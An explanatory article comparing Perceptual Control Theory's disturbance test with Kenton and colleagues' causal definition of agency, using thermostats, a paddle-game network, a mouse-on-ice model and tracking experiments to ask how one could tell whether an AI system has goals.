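# Feedback control within an episode and adaptation through retraining as evidence that an AI system has goals

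## What do the two views of agency say, and what do they disagree about?

In artificial intelligence and the behavioural sciences, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. It is hard to tell by watching a machine whether it has goals, because a machine that aims at a result and one that merely happens to produce it can behave alike for a long time. Two research traditions try to settle the question by experiment. Psychologists in Perceptual Control Theory (PCT), which applies engineering control theory to living things, disturb a system while it runs and look for a quantity that it protects from the disturbance. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a paper written largely at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, asks instead whether the system would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects.

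Suppose a thermostat set to 20 degrees runs the heater in a living room, and a neural network has learned a simple video game in which it slides a paddle left and right to catch a falling ball. To test whether the thermostat has the goal of a warm room and the network has the goal of catching the ball, we could disturb them while they run. We could open a window and see whether the heater makes up for the lost heat, or shove the paddle sideways and see whether it comes back under the ball. We could also change what their actions do, by rewiring the heater so that it cools the room or by swapping the game's left and right controls. A machine can do well on one kind of experiment and badly on the other, and the two views of agency disagree about what to conclude when this happens.

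### Policies, episodes and loops

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. In the paddle game, it takes in the brightness of each point on the screen and outputs a choice of left or right. The choice depends on the network's weights, which are numbers inside it that training adjusts. In reinforcement learning, a common training method for games, the network plays repeatedly while an algorithm changes the weights so that moves that led to high scores become more likely.

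An episode is one continuous run at the task with the weights fixed throughout, which here means one game. A policy is the rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does, and a trained network whose weights no longer change has a frozen policy. Behaviour under a frozen policy can still vary from second to second, because the same rule moves the paddle left when the ball falls on the left and right when it falls on the right. The thermostat also has a policy, supplied by an engineer, of heating when the room is too cold. A creation process is whatever produced a system's policy, such as training, design or evolution.

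The room's temperature determines what the heater does, and the heater in turn changes the room's temperature. A circle of causes like this is a closed loop. Its feedback is negative when an error, the gap between a sensed quantity and the value at which the system holds it, leads to actions that shrink the error. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, describes such loops with a pair of equations. For a heater whose output rises in proportion to the error, and a sensor that reads correctly, they come to this:

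*u* = *O* × (*r* − *T*)

*T* = *F* × *u* + *d*

*u* is the heater's output, *T* is the room's temperature, and *r* is the reference value near which the system keeps *T*. *O* measures how strongly the thermostat reacts to an error, *F* is how many degrees each unit of output adds, and *d* is the temperature the room would have with the heater off. If *r* is 20, *O* is 19, *F* is 1 and *d* is 10, both equations hold only when *T* is 19.5. If cold air then lowers *d* from 10 to 0, the room cools by only half a degree, to 19, because the heater's output doubles. *T* is the controlled variable of this loop, meaning the quantity that the system keeps near a reference value by countering disturbances.

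### A disturbance and a mechanism change

The cold air changed *d* but not *F*. Here, a disturbance is an outside influence that pushes on a variable without changing how actions affect that variable. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, a founding statement of PCT, Powers (1978) separates the two algebraically by writing the sensed quantity as the sum of one term for the effect of the system's own output and another for every other influence.

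Rewiring the heater so that it cools changes *F* from 1 to −1 without directly changing the temperature. This is a mechanism change, a change in how one variable depends on others. It reverses the heater's polarity, the sign of its effect on the room's temperature. When the room is cold, the thermostat now switches on a device that makes the room colder.

A change in mechanism can be less drastic. Suppose the heater only weakens, so that *F* drops to 0.5 while *d* stays at 10. The room then settles at about 19.05 degrees, and the heater runs nearly twice as hard as before. The policy is the same, since the thermostat still multiplies the error by 19. But someone who watches only the output could mistakenly conclude that the system had found a new policy for the changed conditions.

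The distinction is slightly less sharp in a real room. An open window lowers *d*, but it also lowers *F* somewhat because the heater's warmth escapes faster. An open window can't turn heating into cooling, so reversing the heater's effect makes a cleaner experiment than weakening it.

Kenton and colleagues draw a similar distinction between setting a variable's value and altering the mechanism behind it, and they also consider whether a mechanism changes while the policy can still be revised. In their example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of a row of three squares, with cheese usually in the right-hand one. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Putting the mouse in the left square in one episode sets a value. Making the ice so slippery, over many episodes, that the mouse usually lands opposite to its choice alters a mechanism.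 A mouse that learns from earlier episodes can then start choosing left to reach the cheese on the right. If the ice had changed for only one episode, after the mouse had settled on its rule, the mouse could not have adjusted.

### Feedback control: Wiener, Ashby and Powers

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the feedback view to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, who tried during the Second World War to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the current state and a goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, then argued that all purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback. On their account, a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful but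 a clock is not, because the clock's movement, however orderly, is not directed toward a particular final condition. Yet their classification also includes purposeful behaviour without feedback along the way, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for any correction.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to know how feedback becomes well adjusted. Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, gives the example of a student at a compound microscope, who must push the slide further right to centre an object that appears too far to the right. The student is clumsy at first and coordinated after a few days. In the terms used above, the student has met a reversed polarity and acquired a new policy. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, a set of lecture notes on Ashby, describes Ashby's proposed mechanism. An inner loop deals with frequent small disturbances to a system's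 main variables. When a step change in conditions drives a vital quantity such as body temperature out of bounds, an outer loop alters the inner one until the whole system is stable again. Di Paolo points out that one may call this a single regulator that withstands both kinds of disturbance, or a simple regulator that has learned, depending on the timescale one has in mind. Ashby's work is part of the history of the feedback view, so some of that history does address changes of policy.

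William Powers gave the view its present form. The theory started with *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior* (1960), which Powers wrote with Clark and McFarland. In a 1978 paper, Powers complained that psychologists had misread a diagram of Wiener's for thirty years. They took the arrow marked "input" for a stimulus, but it stood for the reference signal, the internal specification of the reference value. The diagram also left out disturbances. On Powers's reading, a control system controls what it senses, varying its actions as needed to keep the sensed quantity near its reference value, and "purpose" in a living thing is another name for the reference signal.

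Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, illustrates this with a boiler attendant who must hold a steam gauge at 300 pounds per square inch. The pressure may drop because someone in another building has turned on a machine, or because the fuel is poor. The attendant cannot see these causes but can correct for them by watching the gauge and adjusting the burner. At its core, the disturbance test consists of pushing on a variable to see whether the system cancels the push. Marken borrows another illustration from William James. Iron filings move toward a magnet much as Romeo moves toward Juliet, but a card stops the filings, whereas Romeo finds a way over the wall. On the feedback view, a system has a goal to the extent that it holds some variable near a reference value against disturbances, regardless of how it came to be built that way. Powers wrote in 1993 that PCT was still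 a minority position in the behavioural sciences.

### Causal adaptation: Dennett and Kenton

The causal view comes from philosophy. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes the intentional stance, a strategy for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. The strategy works for people, chess computers and, to some extent, thermostats. Dennett considers thermostats a degenerate case, barely worth attention, because one could connect the same control mechanism to a water tank or a train and it would regulate water or speed without any internal change. Richer systems are harder to transplant. Dennett writes that when such a system is put in a changed environment, its internal state changes to one that works there.

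Kenton and colleagues take from Dennett the idea that an agent's outputs are "moved by reasons", and turn it into a claim about what the agent would do under other conditions. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew that customers responded differently to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. They therefore define an agent as a system that would come to follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. Their formal version of the definition uses causal graphs and makes it testable in principle.

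The thermostat is not an agent on this definition. Kenton and colleagues observe that an existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater cooled the room instead. But its designers, had they known about the heater, would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its creation process does count as an agent. They treat trained networks the same way. A frozen policy is generally not an agent, because it will not change when its actions come to have other effects. The policy together with the training process that produced it is an agent, because training in a different world would have yielded a different policy. On their view, the fact that retraining would change a network is evidence that this larger system is an agent, not that the frozen network is.

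### Where the two views part, and why it matters for AI

Neither view attributes a goal to the rock or the iron filings, but they disagree about the thermostat. Some of that disagreement is about the word "agent", since an engineer could accept every fact on both sides without caring which machine deserves the name. The two views also disagree in substance about where to look for a goal. Powers looks at the running loop and the reference value it maintains. Kenton and colleagues hold that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them, so someone who examines only the running loop will miss it.

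A trained network is also hard to classify under Powers's view. Powers distinguishes artificial control systems, whose users set the reference value from outside, from organisms, which set it internally. The paddle network has no setting that lets a user change its reference value. If it keeps the paddle near the ball, that reference value came from training, and Powers's distinction does not settle whether to call it the network's own purpose.

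Recent writers on language-model agents also disagree about what an agent is. In this literature, *agent* usually means a language model connected to tools such as a web browser. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) defines an agent by a closed loop with its environment around some task objective, much as Wiener might have. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) adds that this loop comes not from the model itself but from the harness, the software that passes the results of each action back to the model. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines agency as the capacity to act on predictions and assigns learning from interaction to intelligence. This is nearly the reverse of the causal definition, because it would allow an agent that never revises its policy. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation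 for Agentic Systems*, prefer a five-level scale, which avoids having to decide whether a thermostat is an agent. The levels range from fixed control laws to systems that build new controllers and objectives for themselves while they run.

The choice has practical consequences. Kenton and colleagues want to identify goal-directed systems because an AI system that pursues a goal competently may do harm in conditions its designers did not foresee. Suppose someone wants to know what the trained paddle network pursues. Pushing the paddle around shows whether the network holds something steady, perhaps the distance between paddle and ball, under the controls it was trained on. Swapping the left and right controls without retraining shows whether the existing policy can cope with the change. The retraining test, which swaps the controls and trains the network again, shows whether training would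 yield a different policy if actions had different effects.

These tests can give different answers. A network could recover from every shove, drive the paddle away from the ball once the controls are swapped, and play as well as ever after retraining. An investigator who tried only the shoves would conclude that the network had the goal of staying under the ball, while one who tried only the swap might see a set of reflexes. An investigator who only retrained the network would learn something about the training process, but would still need to argue that the finished network shares that process's goal.

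Not everyone can run all three experiments. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), a summary for general readers, presents causal diagrams as a way to spot risky incentives before training begins, which suits a developer who can still change the training. An outside evaluator with access only to the finished network can do no more than disturb it or change its world. Language models make the evaluator's task harder, because what a model reads during an episode, such as an error message or a statement that the controls are now reversed, may change its behaviour without changing its weights.

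## How does a disturbance reveal what a system is controlling?

Someone who pushes on a variable and sees it barely move has learned something only if it ought to have moved a good deal. How much a control loop can absorb follows from the thermostat's two equations, written here to fit any simple loop:

*output* = *O* × (*r* − *p*)

*p* = *F* × *output* + *d*

In PCT, *p* is the perception, the signal inside the system that stands for the controlled variable. For a thermostat whose sensor reads correctly, *p* is the room temperature. The other symbols mean what they did before.

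Suppose the perception is one degree below the reference value. The controller turns that error into *O* units of output, and each unit adds *F* degrees, so one trip round the loop sends back a correction of *O* × *F* degrees. This product is the loop gain, *G*. The living-room thermostat has a loop gain of 19 × 1, or 19. (A sensor that magnified or shrank what it measured would contribute a third factor.) Putting the first equation into the second and solving for *p* gives:

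*p* = (*G* × *r* + *d*) / (1 + *G*)

Any change in *d* therefore changes the controlled variable by that amount divided by 1 + *G*. With no loop, *G* is zero and a 10-degree fall in *d* cools the room by 10 degrees. A loop gain of 19 cuts that to the half degree found earlier, and a loop gain of 99 would cut it to a tenth of a degree. The disturbance still shows up in the output, which at high gain comes close to (*r* − *d*) / *F*, the amount needed to cancel it.

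*O* does not appear in that last expression. *Doing Research on Purpose* (Marken, 2014) describes the problem this creates for psychology, which Powers called the behavioural illusion. When an experimenter plots a control system's actions against the disturbances acting on it, the curve describes the environment rather than the system. For example, plotting a heater's output against the outdoor temperature would show how powerful the heater is but almost nothing about the thermostat.

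High gain can make a control loop overshoot, because real loops take time to respond. Suppose the thermostat reads the temperature once a minute and immediately sets the heater to 19 times the error. If the room is half a degree away from its balance point, the next setting puts it 9.5 degrees off on the other side, and the one after that puts it about 180 degrees off. Moving the output only part of the way at each step can prevent this. If the heater goes a fortieth of the way to its new setting each minute, the room's distance from its balance point halves every minute. Marken notes that a control system works properly only if a higher loop gain goes with a slower response. All of this assumes that *G* is positive, which is no longer true if someone reverses the heater's polarity.

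### The disturbance test, step by step

Marken gives a short version of the test that comes from the psychologist Philip Runkel. Spelled out more fully and applied to the paddle network, it goes like this:

1. Guess a variable and its reference value. Here the guess might be the horizontal gap between paddle and ball, with a reference value of zero.
2. Predict what the variable would do if nothing protected it. If we shove the paddle 30 pixels to the left and nothing reacts, the paddle stays 30 pixels to the left of where it would have been.
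3. Apply the disturbance, without altering what the controls do.
4. Compare the result with the prediction. If the paddle stays displaced, discard the guess. If it comes back under the ball, keep the guess for now.
5. Rule out other causes. The paddle may have come back because the game's own program returns it to the centre after any jump.
6. Check that the system can sense the variable and affect it. If we blank out the ball on the network's screen, or disconnect the controls, the resistance should stop.
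7. Try rival guesses that would also explain the result, and look for a disturbance that separates them.

The comparison in step 4 also lets the experimenter measure the loop gain, *G*, without opening the thermostat. The expected fall in temperature divided by the actual fall equals 1 + *G*. Here the expected fall is 10 degrees and the actual fall is half a degree, so the ratio is 20 and *G* is 19.

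Step 5 matters because many things resist a push without controlling anything. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, mentions a nail, which holds an object still, and a ball in a bowl, which rolls back toward the bottom. A steady push leaves the ball displaced in proportion to the push, whereas some control systems remove a steady error completely. But the thermostat above also leaves a small error in proportion to the disturbance, so a residual error alone doesn't distinguish a thermostat from a very steep bowl. Kennaway's other criterion, that a control system draws on a source of energy to hold its variable in place, is more helpful here. The room cools if the heater loses power, whereas the bowl has no power supply to cut off.

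For step 6, *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* quotes advice from Mansell and Huddy that the experimenter must work out what the disturbances are, what the subject can perceive, and how the subject can change what it perceives. For example, a thermostat can't control humidity, even if the humidity happens to stay steady.

Kennaway gives a good example of step 7. If someone puts a candle next to a room thermostat, the rest of the room gets colder, because the warmed sensor turns the furnace down. Before the candle, the temperature of the room and the temperature at the sensor were equally good guesses about what the thermostat controls. Afterwards, only the temperature at the sensor fits. Kennaway also points out that the disturbance must be of a size and speed that the system can handle, since a thermostat can't keep a room warm if its outer wall has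 just fallen off.

Some researchers thought that a person running to catch a ball moves to keep the ball's path straight in their visual field. Marken describes how Shaffer and colleagues tested this idea in 2004 with a Frisbee, whose flight is irregular enough to bend that path unless the catcher moves to keep it straight. Video of the catches showed bent paths, so straightness was not the controlled variable. The remaining candidates included a path made of several straight pieces and the speed at which the object appears to rise.

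### Distance or angle?

Sometimes the subject cannot cancel the disturbance that would distinguish between two guesses about what it is controlling. For these cases, Marken proposes simulating a control loop for each guess and seeing which simulation behaves more like the subject.

Marken used a disturbance to test what people control when they use a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moves up and down a screen. They might control the vertical distance between the two or the angle of an imaginary line from cursor to target, since both are zero when the two are level. Moving the target sideways, away from the cursor, changes the angle that a given vertical distance produces, but not the vertical distance itself. Two participants, one of whom had Marken's initials, each did ten one-minute trials, with an easy and a hard target motion at each of five sideways separations of up to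 980 pixels.

Both people tracked less accurately as the separation grew. The simulation that controlled angle got worse in the same way, and its accuracy across the separations matched theirs with an *R*² of .99 on average, where 1 is a perfect fit. The simulation that controlled distance was about equally accurate at every separation, and its *R*² was .51. Loop gain explains the difference. For small gaps, the angle is roughly the vertical distance divided by the separation, so doubling the separation halves the angle produced by a given vertical distance. This halves the gain of the loop that controls angle and makes its control less accurate.

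A defender of the distance hypothesis could reply that people see vertical distance less well when the target is far off to the side. To allow for this, Marken gave the distance model a dead zone, a range of small gaps it could not detect, and made it wider at larger separations. With this change, the model matched the participants' overall accuracy very well, but it needed four separately fitted widths. The angle model also needed a change, because it tracked much better than the participants did, but adding random noise of 3% of its output range, the same at every separation, was enough.

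Because the two models were equally accurate overall, Marken compared the cursor movements moment by moment and found that the angle model matched both participants more closely. The repaired distance model lagged behind the target by a constant amount, whereas the participants' cursors wavered around it. This is good evidence about these two people. The experiment also shows how the test can go wrong. An experimenter who had never varied the sideways separation would have found that the participants resisted every disturbance to vertical distance, and would have stopped testing there.

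### The knot and the kangaroos

In the tracking task, the experimenter had a list of plausible guesses. Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017), in *Control blindness*, studied how well people do without one. They filmed two people at a whiteboard, each with a pen hooked through one end of a pair of rubber bands joined by a knot. The person on the right moved their pen around. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot on the board, but viewers did not hear this instruction. Because the bands pulled the knot both ways, the person on the left had to mirror the other's movements to keep it there, and drew a complicated figure as a by-product.

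None of the roughly 100 viewers in the first study worked out what the person on the left was trying to do, though many thought it was to draw something. In the second study, where the description of the video mentioned the knot, 26 of 203 new viewers (13%) got the right answer. In the third, five of the 40 people told to watch the knot and four of the 39 told to watch the left-hand pen answered correctly, so telling viewers to watch the knot made no detectable difference.

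To support the claim that only the knot mattered, Willett and colleagues simulated a control loop that sensed nothing but the knot's position. The simulation accounted for 97% of the variation in the left-hand pen's movements, and it drew the same figure although it had no information about the other pen and no goal of drawing anything. It fit best when the loop held the knot slightly to one side of the dot. The researchers attributed this to the person's viewing angle, which made the knot appear to be over the dot when it was not. The close fit alone would prove little, because they had adjusted six numbers to match a single 32-second clip, but they also knew what instruction the person had been given.

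The viewers were watching a disturbance test, since the right-hand pen kept pulling at the knot and the knot did not move. They failed to identify the knot's position as the controlled variable because it was the least noticeable thing in the picture. Good control keeps a variable nearly constant through actions that change all the time, and people tend to notice the actions.

### Why recordings mislead

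Statistical methods can lead to the viewers' mistake as well. Many methods for inferring causes from recorded data assume that if one variable affects another, the two will be correlated. Kennaway showed that control systems violate this assumption, known as faithfulness, in normal operation.

Kennaway simulated a loop whose output rises while the controlled variable is below its reference value and falls while it is above. A smoothly wandering disturbance acted on the controlled variable for 1,000 simulated seconds. The output's correlation with the disturbance was −0.999, although neither acts directly on the other. The controlled variable, which both directly affect, had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance. In a run of that length, correlations below about 0.05 are indistinguishable from zero.

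The zero correlations result from how the loop works. If the reference value is zero, the output's rate of change is proportional to the negative of the controlled variable. Kennaway proves that a smooth, bounded quantity has no correlation, in the long run, with its own rate of change. For example, a child's swing passes any given point moving forward as often as moving back. So the controlled variable cannot correlate with the output, and because the output mirrors the disturbance, the controlled variable can hardly correlate with the disturbance either. Someone with only the recordings would connect the disturbance to the output and leave out the controlled variable, through which the disturbance affects the output.

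Not every loop behaves this way. In the idealised thermostat, whose output depends only on the present error, the room's temperature follows *d* exactly, at a twentieth of the size. A correlation coefficient ignores size, so perfect instruments would show a correlation of 1 between the two. But a thermometer that is often wrong by a degree would hide a half-degree change. Kennaway also found that the pattern of correlations changed completely when the disturbances were much too fast for the loop to counter.

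Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, accepts that self-regulating systems break the faithfulness assumption by design but denies that this ruins causal inference. A model of the moment-to-moment dynamics can represent the feedback loop, and a model of the settled system can correctly show that outdoor cold makes no difference to indoor temperature. This is a fair defence of causal modelling, but it is less useful for identifying goals, because the settled model would be the same for a heated room and for a room that the cold cannot reach. To tell them apart, the experimenter needs a reason to expect the cold to get in, and then needs to find what is stopping it.

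Marken's data from human trackers look much like the data from Kennaway's simulation. One participant used a mouse to keep a cursor on a stationary target while a computer pushed the cursor, and typically missed by about 1% of the cursor's range. The cursor's position, which was all the participant could see of the disturbance, accounted for only 5% of the variation in the mouse movements, or 12% after Marken allowed for the best-fitting reaction delay. A simulated control loop accounted for 99%, although the comparison was slightly uneven because the simulation also received the record of the computer's pushes. A formula that predicted the mouse movements directly from those pushes would also have fitted almost perfectly, but it would have implied that the participant was reacting to something that was not on the screen.

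A second task shows more clearly why intervention is needed. The participant had to move the cursor to an upper or a lower target depending on its colour. A stimulus-response model and a control-loop model each accounted for 91% of the variation in the mouse's position, and more recordings of the same kind would not have separated them. When Marken added a disturbance that pushed the cursor off course, the control-loop model still accounted for 87% of the variation, but the stimulus-response model fell to 47% because it could not correct for the push.

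### What the test requires of a trained network

Nobody appears to have published a test that disturbs a trained network to find out which variable it controls. The closest is an experiment in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*. The researchers froze the policies of 21 networks trained to move a simulated two-legged runner, then perturbed each run partway through. They measured how predictable the interaction between network and environment was before and after the perturbation. This measure can reveal that something has gone wrong, but the researchers did not try to find out what, if anything, the networks were holding steady.

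The network has to be running in a live loop with its environment, since its moves cannot affect a recording. A simulator lets us rerun the same moment exactly, which a psychologist cannot do with a human subject. We save the paddle game at some instant, run it forward without interference, and list the network's moves. Then we return to the saved instant, shove the paddle, and replay the listed moves regardless of what is on the screen. This shows what happens to the gap when nothing reacts to the shove. Finally, we go back once more, give the same shove, and let the network respond. Any chance events in the game must come out the same way in each run. The difference between the last two runs is the network's resistance, which we can calculate without guesswork.

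If the paddle has no time to get back after a shove before the ball lands, its failure to return isn't evidence about goals. A large shove may also produce a screen unlike anything in the network's training, and the network may behave oddly simply because the screen is unfamiliar. It makes sense to start with small shoves and repeat them across the whole screen, since a learned policy may correct errors in one region and ignore them in another.

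It would help to practise on a player whose controlled variable is already known, such as the program in *High Performance Across Two Atari Paddle Games* (Gulrez and Mansell, 2021). It plays the old video games Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and Pong, a kind of table tennis. The program is a stack of four control loops. The top loop senses the distance between paddle and ball and has a reference value of zero. Its error sets the reference value for the loop below, which controls the paddle's direction. That loop's error sets the reference value for a third loop, which controls the paddle's position, and the bottom loop controls the button presses. The designers set the gain of every loop to 1 because they had no reason to prefer another number, and they did not train the program.

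The program's best score at Breakout was 862. DQN, a well-known learning system that trained on 10 million frames, scored 401, and the human record that Gulrez and Mansell cite is 864. The program's best score at Pong was 18 out of a maximum of 21, which several trained systems reach. These are its highest scores from 500 games, and its average at Breakout was far lower, though still above 400. Its designers, not the program itself, chose the distance between paddle and ball as the quantity to control, and they wrote the code that locates both on the screen. Even so, the program shows that keeping a paddle near a ball is enough to play these games well. A trained network with a high score might be doing the same, but we cannot tell from the score whether it is.

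Near the end of a game of Breakout, with one or two bricks left, the ball could settle into a repeating path that never hit them. The program kept the paddle under the ball, and the designers had to add random noise to break the cycle. A disturbance test would correctly identify the distance between paddle and ball as the controlled variable. Nothing in the program worked toward clearing the bricks, although a spectator would have said that was the point of the game.

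### Where the test falls short

Mistakes about what a system is controlling most often come from variables that normally move together. In the online demonstration *Just Following Instructions* (Marken, 2017), people try to keep a disk on the screen at a constant size while the computer disturbs it. They do well as long as the six disks around it stay the same size. When the surrounding disks grow and shrink, the central disk grows and shrinks with them, and in Marken's sample results control is nearly three times worse. In both cases, people were controlling the disk's size relative to its neighbours. The same problem arises with the paddle network. If balls always fall straight down, "stay under the ball" and "go to where the ball will land" are the same policy, and only a ball that falls at a slant can distinguish them. *Measuring human behavior through controlled perturbations* formally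 requires that, for any two rival models, an experiment include at least one disturbance to which they respond differently.

The test works best on a quantity that a system maintains, such as a temperature or a distance, because an experimenter can disturb it at any time. A person who wants to post a letter has nothing left to maintain once it is posted, but an experimenter can still put an obstacle in the way beforehand and see whether the person goes around it. William James distinguished Romeo from iron filings in this way. But a snake's strike is over too quickly for the snake to correct it, so a disturbance during the strike would reveal no controlled variable even if the strike had a goal.

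Marken would extend the idea of a controlled variable to single acts. In an experiment where people say whether two drawings show the same object, Marken treats the match between the drawings and the answer as the controlled variable, with "correct" as its reference value. This makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any successful act counts as control once success itself is the variable. It also becomes unclear what an experimenter should disturb to test for control.

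The experimenter can test only the variables someone has thought of. If a network fails to resist ten different disturbances, the experimenter can rule out ten guesses, but the network may still control something else. A positive result also has limits. *Ensoul* (2023), which proposes a design for self-organising low-power machines, applies the same test to natural and artificial systems, but notes that it identifies only what a system controls during a particular task. The test does not list everything the system could control, or show what would make it switch from one variable to another. A paddle network that has only faced one ball may pass every test for staying under it, but those tests would not show which ball it would follow if the game served two.

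## How does the causal definition decide whether a system is an agent?

Under the causal definition, whether a system is an agent depends on whether its policy would have been different if its actions had different effects. When we disturb a running system, we instead take its policy as given and watch what the policy does. To make the definition precise, Kenton and colleagues extended a standard tool, the structural causal model, so that it could represent the causes of a policy.

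A structural causal model gives each variable an equation for calculating its value from its direct causes and some random noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect produces a causal graph. To model an experiment that forces a variable to a certain value, we replace its equation with that value and leave the other equations unchanged. We can also replace a variable's equation with a different one, which changes how the variable responds to its causes.

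The example of the mouse on the ice has three variables. *D* is the mouse's choice of left or right, *X* is the square it ends up in, and *U*, its utility, is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows run from *D* to *X* and from *X* to *U*. The mouse lands on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9.

### Giving every variable a mechanism

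In an ordinary causal model, *p*, *q* and the mouse's policy are fixed parts of the equations. Kenton and colleagues turn them into variables. In their mechanised model, every ordinary variable has a partner, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The iciness of the floor, *p*, is the mechanism of the mouse's position. The cheese distribution, *q*, is the mechanism of its utility, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism of its choice.

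An arrow between two mechanisms, called a mechanism edge, means that changing the first would change the second while everything else stayed fixed. Researchers who infer causes from data often assume that there are no such edges. For example, a mountainous country and a flat one have different altitudes, but the physical law that makes high places colder is the same in both. An agent's policy violates this assumption because it depends on the mechanisms around it.

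We can calculate when the mouse's policy ought to change. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead:

chance of cheese after choosing right = *p* × *q* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*)

With the values above, this is 0.675 + 0.025, or 0.70, and choosing left gives 0.30. If we lower *q* to 0.1, the two values swap, and a mouse that knows about the change will go left. So there is a mechanism edge from the cheese distribution to the policy. If we make the ice so slippery that *p* falls below one half, the better choice also reverses, so there is another edge from the iciness to the policy.

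Some changes of mechanism make no difference to the policy. The advantage of right over left works out as:

(2*p* − 1) × (2*q* − 1)

At the original values this is 0.40. Lowering *q* from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces it to 0.10, but right is still the better choice, so a sensible mouse keeps going right. An experimenter who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the mouse didn't care where the cheese was.

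Until something changes, a mouse that goes right out of habit behaves just like one that wants the cheese. Kenton and colleagues raise this as an objection to an earlier definition by Orseau and others, which counts a system as an agent if an objective gives a compact description of its behaviour. "Go right" already describes the mouse's behaviour about as briefly as possible, so an objective can't shorten the description. A definition that considers only what a system actually does also can't exclude a rock that happens to fit a pipe.

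### Is the mouse after the cheese or the square?

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese distribution, but presumably it wants the cheese and doesn't care which square it stands in. To distinguish between these possible goals, the experimenter cuts links in the causal chain and checks which adaptations remain.

Suppose we hand out the cheese by tossing a coin, regardless of where the mouse is. This amounts to setting *q* to 0.5, so going right has no advantage, whatever *p* is. A mouse that knows about the coin has no reason to change its policy when the ice changes. It had been adapting to the ice only because its position affected its chance of getting cheese.

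We can't show in the same way that cheese is a means to something else, because nothing in the model comes after it. A second check is to make the ice so slippery that the mouse is equally likely to land on either side whatever it chooses (*p* = 0.5). The mouse then stops adapting to the cheese distribution too, which shows that it had been adapting because its choice could affect the outcome.

Kenton and colleagues call a mechanism edge terminal if it passes both checks. For an edge from the mechanism of *W* to the mechanism of *V*, the conditions are:

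1. *V*'s mechanism still responds to *W*'s mechanism when nothing further along responds to *W*.
2. *V*'s mechanism stops responding to *W*'s mechanism when nothing further along responds to *V*.

The edge from the cheese distribution to the policy is terminal, unlike the one from the iciness. In the mouse example, *W* is the utility and *V* is the choice. The experimenter has to make the cuts as lasting changes of mechanism so that the system can learn about them.

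### From experiments to agents

The procedure has two parts. Algorithm 1 draws the graph from experiments. For every ordered pair of variables, including the mechanisms, it holds all the others fixed, varies the first, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second changes. The mouse model has six variables, so it has 30 ordered pairs. Algorithm 1 then applies the two checks to each mechanism edge to see whether it is terminal.

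Algorithm 2 identifies agents from the finished graph. It labels a variable a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, *D* is a decision, *U* is its utility and *X* is a chance variable. A system therefore includes an agent if and only if its graph has at least one terminal edge.

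Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms recover the correct description of a system under five assumptions. The most demanding is that agents respond optimally to every combination of mechanism changes. If *q* fell to 0.45, for example, left would give the mouse a 0.525 chance of cheese and right a 0.475 chance. An ideal mouse would switch because of that small difference, but a real one might never notice it. To respond optimally, every agent must also find out about each change.

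The other assumptions are more technical:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected piece of the graph, separate from those of other agents.
- An agent that is indifferent between policies always picks the same one, so that it never switches for no reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges coming in.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way, including not at all.

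In the proof, if *D* really is a decision, the experimenter can make the floor perfectly grippy and always put the cheese on the right. An optimal mouse then goes right. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the left, the mouse goes left, which reveals the edge. When the experimenter then stops the mouse's choice from affecting its position, all policies do equally well, so a mouse that switches policies only when it has a reason to gives no false sign of adapting.

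The theorem assumes a system made up of agents with utilities and shows that the algorithms can find them. It doesn't show that everything that adapts is an agent, because the assumption about terminal edges excludes things that adapt without being agents. Ånestrand (2024), in *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective*, a master's thesis that develops the same framework, points out that a mechanism may settle on a value without optimising anything. Kenton and colleagues accept that their algorithm may find false agents when the assumptions fail, but they list weaker conditions under which it will still find every real decision, mainly that the model includes something the agent cares about and that the experimenter can make changes large enough to alter the agent's best policy.

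Kenton and colleagues also give examples in which the first technical assumption fails. If a person and a robot share the same utility, for example, Algorithm 2 treats them as a single agent. When there are several agents, each one's best policy depends on the others', so a change may have more than one rational outcome. Kenton and colleagues assume there is only one, whereas *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) works with the whole set of possible outcomes.

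A more forgiving approach would measure how well a system adapts. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a follow-up by several of the same researchers, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest using regret, which is the reward a system loses compared with the best it could have done. A mouse that kept going right after *q* fell to 0.1 would have a regret of 0.40 per episode. Regret would distinguish a slightly clumsy mouse from one that ignores the cheese, which a yes-or-no test under ideal assumptions cannot do.

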